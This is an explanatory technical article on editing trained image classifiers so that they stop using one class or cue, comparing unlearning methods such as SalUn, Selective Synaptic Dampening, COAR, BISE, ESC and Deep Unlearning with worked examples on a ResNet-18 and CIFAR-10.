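# Suppressing a chosen feature in an image classifier by editing part of the network

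## What does it mean to suppress a feature by editing part of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. Suppressing a feature means changing a trained network so that it stops using one thing it learned but keeps using the rest. The feature may be a whole class ("airplane"), one person's face, or a background cue such as snow. The edit changes only the parts of the network that carry the feature.

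One motive for such edits is privacy law. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, cite the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, under which model owners must delete personal data on request. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning*, trained a network on a public collection of face photographs and then edited it to remove one person. Other edits aim to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, worked on a classifier that labelled household objects "iPod" when someone stuck a note with that word on them. Researchers can also use edits to study how a network works. Part of a network may respond to snow without affecting the label "ski resort", and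 switching that part off tests whether it affects the label.

One example is a ResNet-18, a small and much-studied network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The network must stop recognising airplanes but still recognise birds and ships. This is harder because birds and ships, like airplanes, tend to appear as compact shapes against a wide stretch of blue. Pramanik and colleagues use the same three classes as an illustration. Their target set is all 5,000 airplane training pictures. Their non-target set, used for contrast, contains a tenth of the training pictures from two or three related classes, here 500 birds and 500 ships.

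### Layers, channels and heads

A network is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts 18 layers with weights in ResNet-18. The early layers have 64 channels, and the number doubles at each later stage, reaching 512, while the grids shrink. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced shortcuts, which carry the input of each block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output, so a signal can survive an edit inside the block.

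After the last block, the network averages each of the 512 grids to a single number. An image has now become a list $h = (h_1, \dots, h_{512})$. The final layer turns the list into ten scores, or logits, one for each class $k$:

$$z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{512} w_{kj}\,h_j + b_k$$

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) writes the classifier as $g \circ f$, where the encoder $f$ turns an image into a representation $h$ and the classification head $g$ turns $h$ into a score for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

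Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the picture into patches and represent each patch by a vector. A channel here is one coordinate of these vectors. For each patch, an attention head computes how much weight to give each of the others and mixes their contents in those proportions. Each layer has several attention heads running side by side, which are unrelated to the classification head. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) edits a transformer whose classification head takes its input from one extra vector that belongs to no patch. Because every block adds to that vector, the paper edits neurons inside the late blocks instead of the vector's coordinates.

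### Why one channel serves several classes

Although there are 512 channels and only ten classes, there probably isn't a set of fifty or so channels that belongs only to airplanes. In the formula for $z_k$, every channel enters all ten scores, with a positive weight in some and a negative weight in others. A pattern that helps with several classes is also more useful in training than a pattern that helps with one.

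Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One channel in its last convolutional layer detected airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the training labels, which included airfield, hangar and runway. The channels that best matched a nameable object were those that mattered to many classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports a similar pattern in an older network, where removing one channel hardly changed overall accuracy. For more than half the channels in one late layer, however, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent.

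Suppressing one feature depends on there being limits to how much features share channels. When Bau and colleagues forced the 20 most important of 512 channels to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else fell from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. That small drop could still include large losses in a few classes, because five classes losing 50 points each would lower the average by only about 0.7 points.

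A channel can serve two classes because they share a visual concept, as dog breeds do, or because unrelated concepts happen to occupy it. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their example of the second case is a channel in a larger ResNet that responds to digital clocks and to cauliflower. Such a channel is usually called polysemantic. Training may pack more features into a layer than it has channels, or the features may simply lie at an angle to the channel axes. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. In the airplane edit, either kind of sharing means that other classes are harmed too. Weakening a sky channel lowers accuracy on birds, and weakening a channel that happens to combine wings with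 frogs lowers accuracy on frogs.

Muizz and colleagues measured the overlap. In their CIFAR-10 network, the quarter of final channels most active for a given class accounted for 83.7 per cent of the total activation on that class's images and 19.1 per cent on all other images. With 100 classes sharing the same 512 channels, the figures were 64.0 and 25.2 per cent.

### A picture with two channels

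If we keep only two of the 512 channels, each image is a point in a plane, with channel 1 on the horizontal axis and channel 2 on the vertical axis. Zero on each axis is the channel's average over the target and non-target images together. Suppose four airplane images are at (3, 2), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is $m = (2, 1)$, so airplanes activate both channels more, on average, than the comparison images do.

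The variance of a channel is the average squared distance from its mean, here 1 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2. The covariance is the average product of the two channels' distances from their means. Here it is 0.5, and its positive sign means that the channels tend to rise together. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ collects these numbers. The second-moment matrix $M$ is the average of $hh^\top$, each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose, with no subtraction of the airplanes' own mean:

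$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \Sigma + mm^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices are equal only when $m$ is zero. Otherwise $M$ also reflects how far the airplanes are from the origin, which is often the most informative thing about them. The difference matters in practice because Pramanik and colleagues use the term "covariances" for second-moment matrices around the joint mean of both image sets.

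The variance along a slanted direction, given by a unit vector $v$, is $v^\top \Sigma v$. This is 1.25 along the rising diagonal of the picture and 0.25 along the falling one. The cloud of airplanes is therefore elongated and tilts upwards, so its long axis doesn't line up with either channel's axis.

Attenuation multiplies a channel's deviation from a reference value by a factor between 0 and 1. Deletion replaces the channel's output with a constant, usually zero, on every image. Projection removes the component along a direction in feature space, which can change every channel that the direction combines. For example, suppose an image has channel values (3, 2) and the reference value is zero. Attenuating channel 1 by half gives (1.5, 2), while projecting out the direction (1, 1) changes both channels and gives (0.5, −0.5).

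### Three choices

Any method of this kind must specify which parts of the network to edit, how strongly to edit them, and how to write the change into the network. UnAct, by Muizz and colleagues, is a simple example. On ResNet-18, it considers only the 512 channels of the last block. In each of 20 rounds, it rescores the channels and picks those with the highest average activation on images of the unwanted class, about 1% of them for CIFAR-10. It then multiplies the weights that compute those channels, and the head's weights on them, by 0.01. Contrastive Subnet Erasure, by Pramanik and colleagues, instead chooses channels by comparing covariance statistics of the target and non-target sets.

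The formula for the scores shows that a change to a channel can be made by editing the weights. Halving $h_j$ gives the same $z_k$ as halving every $w_{kj}$ that multiplies it, and any constant shift in the channel can be added to $b_k$. This is called folding, and it leaves the network's size and speed unchanged. Another option is to keep the original weights and change the channel while the network runs. Kim and Do describe a version that adds a vector to the encoder's output. It has to check every image to see whether the edit applies, and anyone who removes the extra step gets the original network back. They also offer a version that trains a few layers to reproduce the shift.

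Fine-tuning the whole network, by contrast, means resuming training on examples of the wanted behaviour, with little control over where in the network the change ends up. It can leave much of the unwanted behaviour in place. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports runs that fine-tuned entire networks on only the retained classes, in the hope that the network would forget the unwanted class. In four settings, the networks still recognised between 48 and 65 per cent of that class's images on average, with a large spread between runs. Fine-tuning can also overshoot. Santurkar and colleagues used it to correct many of the "iPod" errors, but the network sometimes then associated the written word with the class of the training example. These are weak forms of fine-tuning. Stronger ones explicitly penalise the unwanted class, and Muizz and colleagues do not claim that their method, which uses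 far less data, outperforms them.

Masking one output is the opposite extreme. It fixes the airplane score at a large negative number, so the classifier can never predict "airplane", but it leaves all 512 values in $h$ unchanged. Judged on accuracy alone, masking does as well as a real edit.

### What counts as success

Suppressing a feature is easy if the rest of the network's performance doesn't matter. In one comparison by Kim and Do, which used a set of aerial photographs, training a network to get the unwanted class wrong reduced recognition of that class to zero, but also reduced accuracy on the other classes from 96.8 to 2.5 per cent. An edit has to suppress the target and preserve the rest, and because they share channels, doing better at one tends to mean doing worse at the other.

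Forget accuracy is the share of the 1,000 airplane test pictures that the network still labels "airplane". Retain accuracy is the share of the other 9,000 test pictures that it labels correctly. Muizz and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes, each from a fresh copy of the network. Before the edit, average forget accuracy was 93.28 per cent and retain accuracy 95.16; afterwards they were 0.00 and 95.59. Pramanik and colleagues combine the measures into a harmonic mean,

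$$H = \frac{2F A_r}{F + A_r}, \qquad F = 1 - A_f,$$

where $A_f$ is forget accuracy and $A_r$ retain accuracy, both as fractions. The harmonic mean punishes lopsided results. A ruined network that answers "bird" to everything has perfect forgetting and a retain accuracy of one ninth, for which $H$ is 0.2; an ordinary average would give a flattering 0.56.

Neither measure shows which of the remaining classes the edit harms. If removing airplanes lowered bird accuracy by 20 points and harmed no other class, retain accuracy, averaged over the nine remaining classes, would fall by only 2.2 points. Classes also differ in accuracy before any edit. The CIFAR-10 network in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) initially recognised 94.9 per cent of ships and 85.5 per cent of birds. In the running example, bird and ship accuracy are therefore worth reporting separately.

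Edited networks are usually compared with a model retrained from scratch without the target class. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models of Muizz and colleagues averaged 95.60 per cent retain accuracy and never predicted the missing class. An edited network can also reach zero forget accuracy without being equivalent to a retrained one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 retrained without automobiles labels most of them "truck", the most similar remaining class. An edited network that spread its predictions for airplanes evenly over the nine other classes would match a model retrained without airplanes on forget accuracy but still behave quite differently.

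Retraining "from scratch" is also a hard condition to meet. Kim and Do report that a traffic-sign classifier retrained without the target class still recognised 41.8 per cent of that class's images on average, probably because it started from a pretrained encoder that had already scored 81.8 per cent before fine-tuning. The networks of Pramanik and colleagues would have the same problem. They were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection that includes airliners, so leaving airplanes out of CIFAR-10 would not produce a network that had never seen one. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) objects to using a retrained model as the standard, arguing that imitating one addresses the removal of data, while the people who ask for a removal often want the knowledge gone.

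## Which parts of the network carry the feature, and how is that measured?

UnAct ranks channels by how strongly they respond to images of the unwanted class. This takes only one pass over those images, but a channel can respond strongly to airplanes without affecting whether the network classifies an image as an airplane. Other methods calculate how steeply the network's error changes with each weight, remove parts and measure how the output changes, or train an on/off switch for each channel. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why these methods can rank the same channels in opposite orders.

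### One airplane picture, two channels

Suppose a classifier has two classes, airplane and bird, and two channels. On some airplane picture the "sky" channel has the value 6 and the "tail fin" channel 0.5. Sky has a weight of 1 in both scores. Tail fin has a weight of 4 in the airplane score and 0 in the bird score, and the bird score also has a constant of 1:

$$z_{\text{air}} = 1\cdot 6 + 4\cdot 0.5 = 8, \qquad z_{\text{bird}} = 1\cdot 6 + 0\cdot 0.5 + 1 = 7$$

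The "airplane" score is 1 higher than the "bird" score. Deleting the sky channel, which is twelve times as active as the tail-fin channel, lowers both scores by 6, so "airplane" still leads by 1. Deleting the tail-fin channel leaves "airplane" at 6 and "bird" at 7, so the network classifies the image as a bird.

Gradients complicate the picture. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gives to the correct label. Here the network gives 0.73 to airplane and 0.27 to bird. For the weight $w_{kj}$ that connects channel $j$ to class $k$, the gradient of the loss is

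$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{kj}} = (p_k - y_k)\,h_j,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The channel's activation is a factor in this product, so an active channel has large gradients on its outgoing weights whether or not it matters. The gradient for the weights in earlier layers that compute the channel depends instead on $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_{kj}$. For the sky channel the two terms of this sum cancel.

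| | Sky | Tail fin |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 0.5 |
| Gradient size, weight in the airplane score | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| Gradient size, the channel's own value | 0 | 1.08 |
| Change in margin after deletion | 0 | −2 |

A ranking by gradient size therefore puts sky first or last depending on which side of the channel the weights are.

A gradient also measures only the slope at the network's current state. If the tail-fin channel had the value 3, the margin would be 11 and the probability of "bird" about 0.00002. All the loss gradients would be close to zero, even though deleting the channel would still change the answer to "bird". When a network fits its training pictures closely, its loss gradients are close to zero on most of them.

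Removing channels one at a time can also miss those that carry the feature. Suppose two channels both detect tail fins, and the next layer produces the same output whether one or both are on. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though deleting both removes the feature.

### Gradient size on the target images

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, introduced the selection of weights by gradient size that later work on forgetting uses as a baseline. They calculate the average loss $\ell_f$ on the target set and mark every weight whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold $\gamma$:

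$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\partial \ell_f / \partial \theta_i\right| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default $\gamma$ is the median, so the mask covers half of all the weights. Fine-tuning then changes only those weights, using random wrong labels for the target images and the correct labels for all other images. Computing the mask requires only the target images and their labels, but fine-tuning takes ten passes over the whole training set. For one class of CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18, this took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining from scratch.

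The mask seems to help, though how much evidently depends on the training that follows it. Fine-tuning on random labels without the mask left the network recognising 10.7 per cent of the unwanted class's training images. With the mask the figure was 0.1 per cent, and overall test accuracy was the same to within a tenth of a point. The two runs also differed in other ways, since Fan and colleagues searched a different range of learning rates for each and tuned the size of the mask. In a separate experiment, the network had to forget a random tenth of its training images instead of a class. Adding the mask cut the network's average distance from a retrained model from 7.15 to 1.15 points with random-label fine-tuning, but only from 4.12 to 4.06 with gradient ascent, which raises the error on the unwanted images.

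A mask covering half the network locates a feature only loosely. Fan and colleagues found that much smaller masks tended to cause too little forgetting and much larger ones too much, and that the best size changed with the number of images. The mask is also chosen without regard to other classes. In the two-channel network, the airplane score's weight on the sky channel has a larger gradient than its weight on the other channel, although the bird score depends on the sky channel just as much. SalUn can tolerate such mistakes because the fine-tuning includes birds and can undo the damage. The choice of weights still matters to some extent. When Fan and colleagues used a random mask in an image generator, the edited generator produced noise for "airplane" and worse pictures of several other classes.

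### Comparing the target with everything else

An edit without fine-tuning has no later step to correct a bad choice, so the other classes have to enter into the selection. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compare each weight's importance on the target set with its importance on all the training data. Their measure of importance is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice this is the squared gradient of the loss, averaged over a set of images $D$:

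$$F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The method selects weight $i$ if $F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D)$, where $D_f$ is the target set and $D$ is the full training set. It then multiplies the weight by $\lambda F_i(D)/F_i(D_f)$, or leaves it unchanged if that factor would exceed 1.

The comparison corrects the ranking in the two-channel network. For a bird picture with the same sky value of 6 and no tail fin, the network assigns "bird" a probability of 0.73. The gradient for the sky channel's weight in the airplane score is again 1.61 in size, so that weight has a ratio of 1 over the two pictures together. The gradient for tail fin's weight is 0.13 on the airplane and zero on the bird, so its ratio is 2. Tail fin now ranks first, although its gradients are small.

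The method needs labels and one pass over the full training set. The owner can then delete the images and keep only one number per weight. Foster and colleagues report a running time of about two minutes on a ResNet-18, including the time to load the model and test the result. In one timing test, the pass over the full data took 84 per cent of the method's own running time, and later requests don't need to repeat it. Removing "rocket" from a network with 100 classes changed 1.7 per cent of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9 per cent to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3 to 74.5 per cent.

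Because the target images are part of the full training set, the denominator $F_i(D)$ can't be smaller than the target's share of the data times $F_i(D_f)$. Airplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so no ratio can exceed 10, and a weight's ratio reaches 10 only if its gradient is zero on every other picture. Foster and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ for all their ResNet-18 experiments on the CIFAR datasets. With the definition above, that setting would select no weights for the airplane class. Their class experiments used datasets with 20 or more classes, where the maximum ratio is higher. The limit also doesn't apply to code that squares the gradient of a whole batch. Even so, a test of this method on CIFAR-10 classes means little without an explanation of how $\alpha$ was chosen. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) restates the rule with only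 the retained images in the denominator, which removes the limit. Foster and colleagues avoided that version because it requires recalculating the denominator for every request, and they argue that the two versions are nearly equal when the target set is small.

The dampening factor is also less gradual than it looks. A selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so its factor is below $\lambda/\alpha$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, even a borderline weight loses more than 90 per cent of its size. The result therefore depends mostly on which weights are selected, and selecting the wrong ones can do a lot of damage.

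Measuring a weight's importance by its average squared gradient inevitably selects some of the wrong weights. Squaring discards the gradient's sign, so a weight that pushes airplane pictures towards "airplane" and one that pushes them towards "bird" can get the same importance. Shrinking the second makes "airplane" more likely. The few pictures on which the network is unsure also dominate the average, because confident answers produce tiny gradients.

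In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) later replaced the Fisher information with the gradient of the length of the network's output vector, which does not require labels. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds*, this version also divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer.

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, compare gradients for much larger units, whole layers or attention heads of a transformer. If $g_l^f$ is the gradient of the forgetting loss for unit $l$, $g_l^r$ the gradient of the loss on retained data and $\theta_l$ the unit's weights, the score is

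$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert g_l^f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert + \varepsilon}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g_l^f, g_l^r)\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first factor is the size of the gradient relative to the weights. The second is small when the two gradients point the same way, since undoing what the network learned about the target would then also undo what it learned about the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, a cosine of 0.9 cuts the score to a tenth of its value at a right angle. RAZOR updates the units above a threshold by a gradient step that combines forgetting and retention, and adds one more unit at a time if the network still recognises the target.

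Ranjan and colleagues tested layer selection on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it with captions. The test uses one caption for the target and one for the rest, so guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy. Updating every layer left accuracy at 51.0 per cent on the unwanted CIFAR-10 concept and 78 per cent on retained images. Updating only the selected layers left it at 52.5 and 89 per cent. Selection therefore kept accuracy on retained images 11 points higher, with almost no reduction in forgetting.

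Ranjan and colleagues' comparison with the older criteria is harder to interpret. Selective Synaptic Dampening forgot as well as RAZOR, at 52.0 per cent, but its accuracy on retained images was only 25 per cent. SalUn kept 83 per cent accuracy on retained images but still recognised the target 97 per cent of the time. They attribute this to SalUn ranking weights by target gradients alone, which they say makes its selection overly conservative. But SalUn's mask lets half the network's weights change, which is hardly conservative, and the method had forgotten almost completely on a ResNet-18. Settings carried over from ordinary classifiers may explain as much of the gap as the criterion does.

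RAZOR's score can't distinguish a tail-fin channel from a sky channel in the same layer. It also relies on the cosine differing between layers. If the gradients were nearly at right angles in every layer, as vectors with millions of entries often are, the second factor would always be close to 1 and the score would depend only on relative gradient size.

### Removing parts and recording the effect

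Deleting a part and running the network measures what a gradient only approximates, but testing parts one at a time gives no credit to duplicates. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, address this with a method called COAR, which deletes many parts at once, at random. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the parts are its 2,306 convolutional filters. Each trial sets a random tenth of them to zero and records the margin on an image $z$, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest other score. After 50,000 trials, linear regression finds the coefficients that best predict the margin $f$ from the set $C'$ of deleted filters:

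$$f(z, C') \approx b^{(z)} + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i^{(z)}$$

Filter $i$ supports the correct answer on that image if $w_i$ is positive and works against it if $w_i$ is negative. Squared gradients can't show this difference because they are never negative.

Duplicate channels now get some credit. In the example of two tail-fin channels, each is missing in about a tenth of the trials, and in those trials the feature's full effect depends on the other. Each channel therefore gets a coefficient of about a tenth of that effect, where deleting them singly would give zero. The linear formula still underestimates the pair, since it predicts that deleting both would remove only two tenths of the effect.

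In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, trained on ImageNet, the linear formula's predictions of the effect of deleting a random 5 per cent of filters had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects. One-at-a-time deletion, the best of the four alternatives tested, reached 0.34. The formula is a clear improvement, but its predictions account for only about 42 per cent of the variance in the measured effects.

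To edit a class, Shah and colleagues calculate the coefficients for some target images $S_T$ and some reference images $S_R$ from other classes, and score each filter with the statistic of a two-sample t-test:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(S_T)/|S_T| + \sigma_i^2(S_R)/|S_R|}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of filter $i$'s coefficient over each set. A filter gets a high score if it consistently supports the right answer much more on target images than on the others. The edit sets the $k$ highest-scoring filters to zero.

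In a class-forgetting experiment, Shah and colleagues partly suppressed the class "chain-link fence" in the ResNet-50 by deleting eight of its 22,720 filters. Accuracy on that class fell from 66 to 20 per cent, while overall accuracy held and no other class had a comparable loss. The edit had the same effect on sketches of the ImageNet classes, which suggests that the filters had more to do with fences than with the texture of particular photographs. Shah and colleagues say that deletion is probably not the best way to edit a network, but they used it to test whether the coefficients identify the right parts.

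What the scores isolate depends on the choice of reference images. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half of the airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set, and the trained network then tended to misclassify other pictures with the square. They compared ten pictures with and without the square. Deleting the 25 filters identified by this comparison raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37 to 84 per cent and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point.

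COAR needs few images but a lot of computation. The ResNet-50 required 100,000 trials, each with a different set of filters removed, although no trial needs gradients. The coefficients are also estimated from networks with filters missing, and Shah and colleagues point out that setting weights to zero shifts activations away from any that occurred in training. A filter may therefore get a high score because removing it disrupts later layers, not because it carries the feature.

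### Circuits

The criteria so far score individual weights, filters or layers, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes circuits as parts of the network's computation that a person may be able to understand, and credits Hamblin and colleagues (2022) with using pruning to automate the search for them in vision networks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a well-known procedure for language models that starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each point, it cuts as many incoming connections as it can while keeping the output within a set distance of the original. It replaces the value each cut connection carried with the value from an input where the behaviour under study doesn't occur.

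*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes a partly automated method by Rajaram and colleagues (2024) that finds a circuit for a visual concept from a few example pictures. The paper criticizes the method for returning a single circuit that merges whatever the examples have in common. A circuit found from airplane pictures might combine sky, wings and tail fins, and someone who wanted to suppress airplanes without affecting how the classifier recognizes birds would have to separate those parts.

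Editing connections is attractive because it could remove the sky channel's link to "airplane" and keep its link to "bird". But this kind of search finds parts that are sufficient to produce the behaviour, while an edit has to target the parts that are necessary for it. If the network had two duplicate tail-fin channels, the search would discard one as unnecessary and report the other. Deleting the reported circuit would leave the discarded channel still detecting tail fins. The parts of a circuit are therefore only candidates for editing, and have to be tested by deleting them.

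### Training the selection itself

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, don't score parts at all. Their method, BISE, freezes the network's weights and gives each filter or neuron a trainable number $m_i$ that acts as a switch:

$$\hat h_i = h_i\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\sigma(m_i/\tau) \ge 0.5\}$$

The switch keeps the filter if $m_i$ is zero or more and removes it otherwise. This step function has no useful slope, so training passes the gradient through the switch as if the step weren't there. The temperature $\tau$ falls during training, which pushes the switches towards being fully on or fully off.

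BISE targets misleading cues, not classes. In one of its test sets, handwritten digits appear on coloured backgrounds, and 99 per cent of the training images of each digit have the same colour. In the test images colour is no guide. The switches minimise

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r(\hat y, y) + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the digit $y$, weighted so that the rare pictures that break the usual pairing of digit and colour count as much as they would in a balanced set. With ten digits and 99 per cent of pictures following the pairing, each exception counts about 890 times as much as an ordinary picture. The second term penalises features that reveal the colour cue $b$. It uses a small extra classifier that predicts the colour from the network's last features, and $I$ is the mutual information between those predictions and the true colour.

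Accuracy on the unbiased test set rose from 88.9 to 96.1 per cent, with about a fifth of the parameters removed and the rest left unchanged. With 99.7 per cent agreement, it rose from 66.1 to 90.8 per cent. Both results come from masks chosen with an unbiased validation set; without one, accuracy at 99.7 per cent agreement was 88.3 per cent. When De Moura Matos and colleagues removed filters at random or by the size of their weights, accuracy never rose above the original network's, so pruning alone doesn't explain the gain.

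Most of the accuracy gain comes from the weighting. The switches reached 96.0 per cent with the weighted loss alone, and adding the colour term raised this to 96.1 per cent and made the network slightly smaller. Without the weighting, accuracy stayed between 91 and 92 per cent with or without the colour term. The useful filters are identified mainly through the few training pictures in which cue and label disagree.

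The method therefore mainly needs those pictures, along with labels for the cue. At the published settings, BISE also needs about 100 passes over the training data to train the switches and another 550 to train the extra classifier. The cue labels can be approximate. On a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender, De Moura Matos and colleagues used a briefly trained second network's predictions as labels, and accuracy still rose from 76.5 to 87.5 per cent.

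A mask can only uncover a subnetwork that already exists in the trained network. In a version of CIFAR-10 where each class mostly came with its own type of image corruption, BISE raised accuracy from 47.2 to 55.4 per cent when class and corruption matched in 95 per cent of training images. When they matched in 99 per cent, accuracy with BISE averaged 23.1 per cent, below the original network's 26.9, and varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning the same pruned networks raised accuracy to 42.4 per cent. With so few exceptions in the training data, the original network may never have learned enough about the objects themselves for any selection of its filters to classify them well.

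## How do covariance statistics separate a feature from what it shares with others?

Training a mask requires labels, gradients and many passes over the data. Covariance methods work from the channel values that a network computes for one or two sets of images, and the selection step needs no gradients. They also account for how channels vary together, unlike methods that score each channel separately.

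### Removing the target's main directions

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *ESC*, use only images of the unwanted classes. They pass these images through the network up to the classification head and stack the feature vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$. A singular value decomposition then writes $Z = USV^\top$. The columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, in order of how much of the features' total squared length lies along each. ESC removes the first $k$ of them from every feature vector that reaches the head:

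$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j\,(u_j^\top h)$$

The direction along which airplane features are longest may have little to do with airplanes. The decomposition does not subtract the mean $m$, so the vectors $u_j$ are the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix $M = \Sigma + mm^\top$. When the mean is long compared with the spread around it, $u_1$ points almost exactly along the mean. For the four airplane images in the earlier two-channel picture, $u_1$ and $m$ are about one degree apart.

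In most convolutional networks the final channels are never negative, so the mean vectors of all classes point into the same corner of the space. Lee and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.5 for every pair of classes, where 1 means the vectors have the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. If airplanes cluster around a sky value of 4 and a tail-fin value of 2, the leading direction is $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$. Removing it from a bird at (4, 0) leaves (0.8, −1.6). The bird loses 80 per cent of its sky value and gains a negative tail-fin value, which no picture produced before the edit.

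How much ESC lowers retain accuracy depends on the network. After ESC removed ten classes of CIFAR-100 at once, a ResNet-18 recognised 0.5 per cent of the unwanted test images, but its retain accuracy fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. A vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, lost no retain accuracy. Transformer features can be negative, so class means can point in more widely separated directions, but this transformer had also been pretrained on a much larger collection than the ResNet. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network lost only one point of retain accuracy but still recognised 10.7 per cent of the unwanted class.

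The number of removed directions seems to matter less than one might expect. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues raised the share removed from 1.7 to 50 per cent, and the harmonic mean of forgetting and retention on test images fell only from 96.5 to 93.0. Half the directions in that feature space were evidently almost unnecessary for classification.

A variant called ESC-T removes single entries of the vectors $u_j$ instead of whole vectors. It trains a mask over the entries until the network misclassifies every target image or a step limit is reached, then rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-100 this brought retain accuracy back up to 76.7 per cent. But training still uses only target images, so nothing prevents the mask from removing an entry that the network also uses for birds.

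The one-sided approach is attractive because it works when the retained data are gone or off limits. Pramanik and colleagues object to "blunt global projections", and the bird example shows why. The projection is blunt both because it changes many channels at once and because ESC chooses its directions without using data from any other class. The second problem can be fixed while keeping the projection.

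### Subtracting what the other classes use

In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) collect features from the target images and from a sample of retained images at the input of every convolutional and fully connected layer. They then decompose the two sets separately. In a convolutional layer, the input is the patch under the filter, so with a 3 × 3 filter a direction spans every channel at all nine positions.

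A complete decomposition always returns enough directions to fill the whole space, for either collection. Subtracting one full space from the other would therefore leave nothing. Kodge and colleagues avoid this by giving each direction a weight that depends on its share $e_i$ of the total squared length, which they call explained variance:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\alpha e_i}{1 + (\alpha - 1)e_i}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the weight equals the share. Larger values push all weights towards 1. If $U_f$ holds the target directions and $\Lambda_f$ their weights on its diagonal, then $P_f = U_f\Lambda_f U_f^\top$ is a soft version of projection onto the target's space. $P_r$ is the same for the retained images. The part that the edit removes is

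$$P_{\text{dis}} = P_f(I - P_r) = P_f - P_fP_r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P_fP_r$ stands for what the two spaces share.

The settings that worked best for removing cats from a VGG11, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 were $\alpha_f = 3$ for the target and $\alpha_r = 100$ for the retained classes. With these settings, if a sky direction has a 10 per cent share in both collections, its target weight is 0.25 and its retained weight is 0.92, so the edit removes 0.25 × 0.08, or about 2 per cent of it. A tail-fin direction with the same share among target images and almost none among the others would lose nearly 25 per cent. The edit applies to every layer, so moderate reductions can add up.

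By the same arithmetic, a direction that occurs only in target images but accounts for just 1 per cent of their squared length has a target weight of 0.03, so the edit barely changes it. Subtraction protects shared directions but does not increase the weight of those specific to the target. The edit can therefore miss a small, reliable cue unless $\alpha_f$ is larger, and Kodge and colleagues found that raising $\alpha_f$ lowers retain accuracy.

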